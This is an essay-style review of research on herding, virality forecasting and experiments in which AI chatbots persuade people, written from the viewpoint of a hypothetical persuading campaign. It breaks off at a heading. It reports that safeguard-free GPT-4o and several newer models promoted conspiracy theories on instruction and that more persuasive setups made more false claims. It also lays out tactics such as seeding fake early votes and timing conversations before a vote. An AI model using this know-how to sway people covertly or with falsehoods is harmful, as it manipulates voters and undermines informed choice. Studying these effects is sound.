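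Van de Rijt argues that most false leads fade in this way. If 80% of people have chosen the worse of two options, at least 80% of the next people must also choose it, or its share will fall. People usually follow the majority less closely than that. In one laboratory game where players guessed which urn a ball had come from, 77% chose the wrong urn when about 90% of earlier players had chosen it. In another study, showing people that a petition had over a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the share willing to sign only from 62% to 67%.

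In the original Music Lab, downloads also came to match the songs' appeal more closely over time. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and the later half matched appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds with visible counts. He then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, such as pictures or pieces of music. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing independently eventually became the more popular one, even though he had given the other a false lead.

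This casts doubt on whether the Music Lab's unpredictability would have lasted. Salganik and colleagues thought more visitors would change little, because their measures had levelled off by the end of the experiment. But those measures used total downloads, which still included the chance early ones, while van de Rijt looked separately at what later visitors chose.

A false lead that is certain to disappear eventually can still last until voting day, so a persuader with a deadline also needs to know how long the correction takes. Suppose only 15% of people would choose an option on its merits, but 95 of the first 100 people choose it. If each later person's chance of choosing it is halfway between 15% and its current share, the gap between that share and 15% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people who have chosen. The gap halves by the 400th person, when the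 option still has 55% of the choices, and the option loses its majority after about 520 people. If people instead give the crowd nine times as much weight as their own preference, the gap doesn't halve until about the 100,000th person.

Van de Rijt also limits his claim to situations where unpopular options remain easy to find, don't lose value by being unpopular, and can be chosen without punishment. A website that hides low-scoring posts doesn't meet the first condition.

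### One vote at the start

Faking a whole ranking requires control of the website, but an ordinary user can cast a vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much a single vote matters on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly gave each comment an initial up-vote, an initial down-vote or neither.

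An artificial up-vote made further up-votes 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. A down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people responded to the down-vote by adding their own and others by voting the comment back up, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor also found little sign that the added votes attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their judgement. The difference between up-votes and down-votes may not hold on other sites, since users of this one tended to vote up anyway. The herding also varied by topic and by whether a friend or an enemy had written the comment.

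The experiment assigned treatments to comments, not to readers, and then recorded each comment's final score. The 25% therefore includes all the copying that followed the first vote. A persuader can sometimes use such an experiment to measure spillover directly, as an average, without forecasting how any particular comment will do. Someone able to add first votes to thousands of comments could test this on a few hundred or a few thousand, see how much scores rise, and then do the same to the rest.

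People exploited herding long before the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the examples of claques, who were paid to applaud or heckle in theatres, and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with fake bids. But a higher score for a comment doesn't mean that more people agree with it, and adding more fake support may add little. In an earlier experiment on a crowdfunding site, van de Rijt and his colleagues gave some projects four donations, some one, and others none. Projects given four later attracted about eight times as many donations as projects given none, but only about twice as many as projects given one, and this second difference could have been due to chance. The gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

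### Political issues that change sides

Choosing a song is very different from choosing a policy. Downloads in the Music Lab were free, the typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, and nobody was already loyal to any of the bands. Salganik and colleagues admit that their market was unlike a real one, but they expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media also affect people's choices.

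Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the design to politics. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on issues that might become controversial, such as banning cryptocurrencies or using robot lawyers. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few existing opinions. Participants in eight worlds saw which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in two other worlds did not.

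When people could see the parties' positions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from about 10 percentage points to between 21 and 29. Which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on an issue was 49%.

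The first ten people to answer in each world had a strong influence on the rest. Their party split on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who answered later. The correlation with the split in the independent worlds was weaker, and the paper gives it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Macy and colleagues did not plant any early answers, but their results suggest that someone who did could often decide which party took up a new issue. In real politics, party leaders often play this role. The paper cites John Zaller's example of President Nixon, who introduced wage and price controls in 1971 and caused a sharp reversal of opinion among ordinary Republicans.

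How much a persuader needs to know here depends on the goal. Getting Republicans in particular to support robot lawyers requires reaching the early responders or the party's leaders. But if the goal is only to make the two parties disagree, the persuader can attach a party label to the issue and let people sort themselves, since it doesn't matter which party takes which side.

Unlike the worlds in the Music Lab, these showed no sign of correcting themselves. Macy and colleagues had designed the experiment with van de Rijt's criticism in mind. In the Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song slightly raised its visible count, which encouraged the next person to download it. Here participants saw only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters didn't change what others saw unless they reversed the lead. The researchers argue that this design is more realistic because most people know which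 party backs a policy but not by how much. They can't rule out that opinions would have converged with many more participants.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people did two tasks before giving their own opinion on each statement. They considered why a party might agree with it, then tried to predict which party would, with a $100 prize at stake. This weakened the herding. The outcome now correlated more strongly with the split in the independent worlds (0.69) than with the first ten answers (0.42). The researchers' best explanation is that the extra tasks drew attention to the content of the statements. If so, early opinions probably matter less on issues that people have already thought about, such as a tram line their town has debated for ten years.

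### Crowds of AI agents

People increasingly ask AI systems to search, compare and recommend things for them, so the crowd that reacts to a popularity signal may include AI systems. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), including Macy, repeated the Music Lab with 168,480 agents based on 13 language models. Each agent had an invented personality and taste in music, chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one independent world, eight worlds that copied the original grid and eight that copied the original sorted list.

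Every model herded in the worlds with visible counts. On average, the agents' recommendations there moved about nine times as far from those in the independent world as people's had in the original grid, and four times as far as people's had in the sorted list. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. The agents' cascades were also less self-correcting than people's.

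More capable models were less susceptible. Under both conditions, models without step-by-step reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable on average. In the sorted list, three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people. The comparison with humans is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to choose exactly four songs, while people could choose as many as they liked. Each world also contained copies of a single model, so a shared error could spread more easily than in a mixed crowd.

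## How well the spread of online content can be forecast

The Music Lab showed that chance can decide which of 48 songs becomes the most popular, but its website was a small, controlled setting. Social media platforms hold records of billions of posts, including the great majority that didn't spread. Researchers have used these records to measure how much of a post's success could be forecast, and how much seeing who shares it first improves the forecast.

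### Forecasts made before posting

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to forecast how many retweets a tweet containing a link would get, using only information that existed before it was posted. They collected tweets with links posted in February 2015, filtered out spam, and kept those that linked to 100 popular English-language sites such as the New York Times, YouTube and Amazon. This left 852 million tweets by about 51 million users. Fewer than 3% of the tweets reached ten retweets.

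For each tweet, the researchers knew which site the link led to, its subject, the time of posting, and how many retweets earlier tweets of the same link had received. They also knew how many followers the user had, how old the account was, what the user usually tweeted about, and the average number of retweets on the user's last 200 tweets. They gave all this to a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user has more than 1,000 followers. They trained the model on the first three weeks of the month and used it to make forecasts for the last.

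Information about content was almost useless by itself, with an R-squared below 0.05 even when the link's earlier success was included. Basic facts about the user gave nearly 0.2, and adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, for the 183 million tweets with complete information. The user's past success alone predicted success nearly as well as all the information together.

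Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether a better model could close the remaining gap. They divide the causes of success into skill, meaning every stable quality of the post and the poster that makes success likely, and luck, meaning randomness that has nothing to do with those qualities. A forecaster who knew each post's skill perfectly would still miss the luck, so

best possible R-squared = 1 − (average variance among posts of equal skill) ÷ (variance among all posts).

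If cascade sizes have a variance of 100 overall and 60 among posts of equal skill, no forecaster can explain more than 40% of the variance (an R² of 0.4).

Nobody can observe skill directly, so the Twitter result gives only a lower limit of 48% on how much of the variation was predictable. The other 52% could be due to luck or to information the model lacked. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of it is luck, because adding many more facts barely improved on predictions from one crude number. That is suggestive, but the added facts may all have missed the same thing. The model's data included the topic of the linked page, for instance, but not whether the tweet was funny.

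To look for the upper limit, the researchers simulated a Twitter with 7 million users, in which each sharer passed a post to each follower with a fixed probability. They could rerun the same post from the same user 1,000 times and see how much its success varied by luck. They defined a post's appeal as the average number of new sharers per sharer, which the earlier branching calculation called *m*. The simulation matched the average cascade size on the real Twitter when *m* was between 0.2 and 0.3.

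If every post had the same appeal and the forecaster knew both the appeal and the poster, the best possible R-squared was about 0.93. When appeal averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's appeal exactly. Martin and colleagues think this happens because a few posts have higher appeal, and their cascades are larger and more erratic. Misjudging appeal also lowered the limit sharply. When appeal was 0.3, the limit fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in judging it rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and nobody can judge the appeal of a joke or a campaign video that precisely before posting it.

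These limits come from a very simple model of sharing, and other models might give different numbers. R-squared is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades, so a forecaster who predicts ordinary posts quite well can still score badly by missing those. Most importantly, the limits apply to predicting the size of a single cascade, which a persuader may not need to do.

### Averages over many posts

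Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, had already found that forecasts can be excellent for groups even when they are poor for individuals. They traced 74 million link posts by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. They used each user's record from the first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second. Of the user attributes they tried, only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links proved useful.

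Bakshy and colleagues' model had an R-squared of 0.34 for individual users. When they grouped users with the same prediction and compared each group's predicted average with its actual average, the R-squared was 0.98. Users with many followers and a good record do better on average, and the model estimated how much better almost exactly. But large cascades are so rare that most of these users don't produce one.

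The group figure matters more to someone who launches many messages, because luck largely averages out over many independent posts, as in the branching calculation. If the tram campaign asks a thousand users from one such group to post its video, it can plan around the total number of reposts, as long as it has estimated the group's average correctly. Bakshy and colleagues likewise advise marketers to target many potential influencers at once and rely on their average performance.

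Their data leave some doubt about whether the predicted average for a campaign would be right. They measured influence on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the biggest successes, so predictions that are well calibrated on that scale could still misestimate the total. They also studied links that people had chosen to post themselves, and they warn that a marketer's message may spread differently. A campaign could settle both questions with a trial of a few hundred posts.

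Knowing more about the content didn't improve forecasts here either. Bakshy and colleagues paid people to rate a sample of links for how interesting they were and how good they made the reader feel. Links with higher ratings spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model did not make it more accurate. People tend to attribute a hit's success to its qualities because they see only the hits. A forecaster also has to identify the many interesting links that don't spread.

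The same study estimated which users a marketer should pay, assuming that each user charges one cent per follower and that finding and signing up each user costs an additional fixed amount. If signing up users costs nothing, the least influential users, who have about 14 followers each, provide more than 15 times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. At $100 per user, fairly ordinary users are still the best value, and the most influential users become worth their price only at around $1,000. These costs are hypothetical, but they suggest that an AI able to find and recruit people cheaply would do better by recruiting many ordinary users than by trying to pick the next star.

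### Forecasts made after the first shares

Forecasting becomes much easier once a post has started to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 public Facebook photos that had been reshared at least five times. From the first five reshares, they predicted whether each photo would reach ten. About half do, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Their model was right 79.5% of the time. It was right 78% of the time using only timing, such as how quickly the reshares came, and 56% using only the photo and its caption. Forecasts also improved as photos spread further, so it was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

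Accuracy is easier to interpret when both outcomes are equally common. Shafiq and Liu (2013), in *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades*, reported more than 90% accuracy in predicting from a Twitter cascade's first links whether it would pass a given size. That figure means little without the share of cascades that passed. If only 5% did, a forecaster who always said no would be right 95% of the time.

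Cheng and colleagues found something close to the Music Lab result outside an experiment. They matched 983 sets of identical photos uploaded by different people. Within a set, typically one or a few copies spread widely and the rest hardly at all. No model that uses only the photo can explain this difference, however well it analyzes images. Yet when the researchers compared how ten copies from a set had started to spread, they could pick the most successful one about half the time, against 10% by guessing. Chance or circumstance may decide which copy gets a good start, but that start can then be observed.

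Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking", and point out that it amounts to saying a post will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. A persuader deciding how to make a successful post, who should post it and how much money to set aside needs advance prediction, which works poorly for single posts. Early observation is useful to someone who can make many attempts. Suppose the tram campaign releases a hundred different videos and each gets five reshares. If it backs 50 of them at random, about 25 will double their reshares, compared with about 40 if it chooses them as accurately as the Facebook model did.

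More recent AI tools have not obviously changed this pattern. Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, tracked 46,578 memes posted in eight language groups between March and May 2025, of which about 5% went viral by their definition. They used Google's Gemini, a language model that can also interpret images, to label each meme's tone, topic, layout and intended audience. They scored forecasts by how well they ranked viral memes above the others, with random ranking scoring about 0.05 and perfect ranking scoring 1. Forecasts based on content alone never scored above 0.13. The best model using all the available data, including how people had responded so far, scored 0.43 after 30 minutes and 0.80 after seven hours.

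Part of that improvement is less impressive than it looks, because after seven hours some memes had already received much of the attention that made them viral. Predictions based on facts about the poster and the community also scored well, at 0.35, but those facts included whether Reddit had moved the meme from its "New" list to its "Hot" list, which nobody could know beforehand.

Dogan and colleagues used Gemini only to label memes, and the models that read memes directly were several years old. A current language model asked to forecast popularity might therefore predict more from the content. The platform also matters. Reddit sorts posts partly by votes within communities, and Twitter in 2015 relied heavily on who followed whom. A feed such as TikTok's, which chooses videos for each viewer, may give more weight to content and less to the poster's record. But the identical photos on Facebook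 show that popularity can vary greatly even when the content is the same.

Identifying a popular video early also doesn't show that paying to promote it will help it spread. If a video spreads quickly at first because viewers like sharing it, buying more views should bring in many more sharers, but if it does so because a popular account posted it, new viewers may ignore it. Dogan and colleagues say more generally that their models find associations and don't show which interventions would change the outcome. A persuader can test whether promotion works by promoting a random half of the videos that start fast and comparing them with the rest.

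### Where large audiences come from

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, tested whether widely shared posts spread through long chains of friends, as the phrase "going viral" suggests. They reconstructed who had picked up a link from whom in about a billion cascades on Twitter, covering news stories, videos, pictures and petitions. For each cascade, they measured the average number of steps between pairs of people. If everyone reposts from one account, any two reposters are two steps apart, so the average is about 2. Long branching chains give higher numbers.

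Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people. Some of these spread through long chains, but most of the largest did not. For pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median cascade had an average of fewer than 3 steps between any two accounts. For petitions the median was 7 to 8, about what a tree of three or four generations would give, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings post them. A cascade's size was almost unrelated to the length of its chains, except for a weak relation in news. Goel and colleagues conclude that a post's popularity depends mainly on the size of its largest single broadcast.

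That broadcast may come from someone other than the original poster. If a singer with ten million followers reposts a stranger's video, the cascade will look like one big broadcast, but the stranger was lucky that the singer noticed the video. A persuader in the stranger's position would have to predict one person's choice, which is also hard. A campaign that owns a large account, or pays the singer, doesn't need to predict that choice.

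This matters for the argument in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. The essay criticises research on digital persuasion for concentrating on how much a message persuades each person who sees it.

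It is hard to dispute that exposure largely determines which messages end up having the most effect. If one tram video wins over 1% of viewers and reaches a million people, it gains 10,000 supporters, while one that wins over 3% and reaches 10,000 people gains 300. Whether the campaign should put its effort into exposure, though, depends on whether it can control exposure. Suppose it relies on sharing, and either video has a 1% chance of reaching a million people and otherwise reaches 10,000. The expected audience is 19,900 for both, so the campaign can expect about 200 supporters from the first video and 600 from the second. It should release the second, even though luck will affect the final number far more than persuasiveness will.

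When a message spreads through sharing, the persuader can't control most of the variation that the essay describes, apart from what comes with a good track record and a large following. When the persuader buys or owns the audience, the persuader chooses the exposure. The Facebook photos give some support for this. Photos posted by pages, which are the accounts of companies, brands and celebrities, had a median of about 74,000 followers, compared with about 1,000 friends and followers for ordinary users' photos. Cheng and colleagues report that 11% of pages' cascades reached 100 reshares, compared with 2% of users' cascades. Forecasts based on the first five reshares were also more accurate for pages' cascades (over 80%) than for users' cascades (just under 70%).

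Producing more content does not necessarily reach more people. In Martin and colleagues' data, the typical tweet from a user with about 100 followers got no retweets, and a newly created account has neither followers nor a record of success. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, and that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news. If so, a persuader whose AI can write a million posts for almost nothing will still have to find readers or pay to reach them.

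## Experiments on AI conversations with individuals

Once a persuader has an audience, the result depends on how much a message persuades people and how long the effect lasts. Researchers have measured both for AI, mostly in randomised experiments. The argument from averages holds only if the effect is also fairly consistent across issues, audiences and models.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. Neither was more persuasive on average, but results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Some of the studies had used GPT-3, by then an old model, or had shown people a single short text instead of holding a conversation.

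### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side.

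Part of this came from the conversation itself. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. The team also tested several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
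| Training on persuasive past conversations (open models) | 0.3 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The 0.3 points from training on past conversations may be due to chance. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among open models that the team had trained in the same way, but not among commercial ones. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A persuader therefore can't tell how persuasive a commercial model is from its size and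 has to test it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They report that this raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method relies on predicting how people will respond, but only up to the end of a conversation, and the predictions can be wrong about many individuals as long as they increase the average effect.

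Personalisation added surprisingly little, at most a point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried giving the model each person's initial opinion and reasons, and tried training it on these together with nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments, so they take the small gain as evidence that people respond in much the same way. If they are right, an argument that works on average can persuade nearly as well as one chosen for a particular person.

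The most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

### How steady the average is

Other experiments found effects in the same direction but of quite different sizes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The conversations were about two US policies, a $15 minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of people who expressed any support for a policy, so their figures aren't directly comparable with movements on a 0 to 100 scale.

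In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on its side by an average of 18.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5 added 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 added 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 added 11.8. The order was the same for both policies, and Claude had also come first in an August experiment. All four models did about twice as well when arguing for the policies as when arguing against them. The researchers can't say whether the models were better at making one case or whether opponents of the policies were easier to move than supporters.

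The August experiment also compared chatbots with a real campaign video about tuition fees. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3. The same group's previous study, which used an older Claude model, found no clear difference between a chatbot and campaign advertising.

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots changed people's views of presidential candidates less than their views of a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in which Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is more than typical political advertising achieves. When the same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effect was above 10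 points. One possible reason is that most voters had probably heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics.

The chatbots had their largest effects on people who initially opposed their candidate, and talking about policies worked better than talking about personalities. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the study, reports similar results for the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It reports 2,306 American participants and notes that people knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

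Chatbots can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version did about equally well in both directions. These are changes from before to after the conversation, without a comparison group, but Costello and colleagues point out that people in similar earlier studies hardly changed their beliefs after chatting about something else.

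Among newer models told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A propagandist who assumed that every model follows instructions would have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-5.2, but could have discovered the problem by reading a few transcripts.

Individual reactions also varied widely around the averages. When the GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people lowered their belief by 40 points or more, over three times the average drop. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to look for characteristics that predicted who would move. Belief after conversations for a theory and belief after conversations against it differed by 17.5 points in the quarter of participants who seemed hardest to move and by 39.1 points in the quarter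 who seemed easiest. A persuader could therefore gain something by selecting an audience, though even the hardest quarter to move responded. People who trusted AI moved more and frequent users of AI moved less, while age, race, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

An average effect measured today may not hold if the model's reputation changes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. If a party's supporters came to see a chatbot as an opponent's tool, the tram campaign's old test results would overstate how well the chatbot could persuade them.

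### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had the skill and the incentive to win. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three experiments covered opinions on ten British policies, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

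The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. AI also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6.

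AI's lead over humans was fairly consistent. It held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers also divided participants in 14 ways, such as by politics and personality, into 49 overlapping groups. AI was clearly ahead in 45 of them, and the difference in the other four could have been due to chance. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with it. These figures measure the gap between AI and humans, which could stay steady even if both became more or less persuasive together.

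No individual human reliably did better than AI either. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in the same experiments. Those estimates pull extreme scores towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI.

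The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of training, in which they practised against the AI, saw how much each of their conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by only 1 point, which may have been chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about human length and wait about as long as a person would, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

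This suggests that AI won by supplying more material, not by understanding people better than an expert does. It also means that a persuader could give up this advantage and still gain from AI, because a campaign could run a million slow chatbots that persuade as well as champion debaters but couldn't hire that many debaters.

### Claims, true and false

The extra material was mostly factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different type of persuader or model. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After allowing for the number of claims, they found no clear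 difference between AI and humans.

That 89% describes the fit to 13 group averages and, as with reposts on Twitter, a close fit for groups doesn't help much in predicting how one person will respond. The slowing test also doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because shorter and later messages made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much.

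Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models one of eight prompts, and the one asking for facts and evidence worked best. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than that plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on listening and talking about personal experience. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

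However, Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based prompt and found no overall benefit. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. In the 4,790 conversations they analysed, opinions changed more when the chatbot urged people to act, but not when it gave more sources and numbers. The result about urging action is only a correlation, and a chatbot may be quicker to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced. Still, a persuader evidently needs to test whether telling a particular model to use more facts makes it more persuasive.

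Claims don't need to be true to persuade. In the comparison with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. In the larger set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the fact-based prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

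The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Both sides of a question such as housing policy have plenty of true facts to choose from, but a false conspiracy theory has fewer to support it. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. The remaining effect came partly from true facts arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

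### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the people from their three opinion experiments, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

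Shorter follow-ups suggest that much of the loss comes early. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third remained in the American election study. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. These figures come from different people, models and issues, so they show only roughly how the effect fades. The ten-month survey was also not part of the original plan, although people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans.

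If the tram campaign's conversations moved people by 13 points, about 5 points might therefore remain after one month and 2 after ten months. Since the campaign knows the date of the vote, it would do best to hold the conversations shortly beforehand. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

An opponent can speed up the decline. Costello and colleagues followed each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory with another in which an AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending lower than at the start. But the correction came immediately and reached everyone who had heard the false claims, which a real opponent could rarely arrange.

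### From opinions to actions

Persuaders often want people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots encourage 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

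AI could also raise money. In the fourth experiment of the comparison with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give away, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect an effect from either.

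How much a condition changed people's opinions did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first petition experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, both indistinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, including appealing to emotion and making a concrete plan to act, added 23.7.

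A likely reason is that the two effects involve mostly different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Someone who already wants voting reform has little room to become more supportive, but may not have signed a petition for it.

The experiments compared so few conditions that they could have missed a moderate correlation, especially as all eight strategies in the second experiment had fairly similar effects on signing. Even so, if the tram campaign chose its chatbot's prompt by measuring opinions, it might pick the one that does least to get supporters to the polls, so it should test prompts on the action it wants or something close to it.

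People who change their minds may also keep quiet about it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9, which could have been chance. Arguments against a theory reduced willingness to post in its favour by 24 points across all the models. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything. But if real behaviour is similar, people whom an AI persuades of something false will spread it less than the change in their private belief suggests.

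AI clearly outdid trained humans at changing opinions and at raising small donations, but all the actions in these experiments required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away a bonus costs at most a pound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own interest is therefore still largely untested.

### People who are paid to listen

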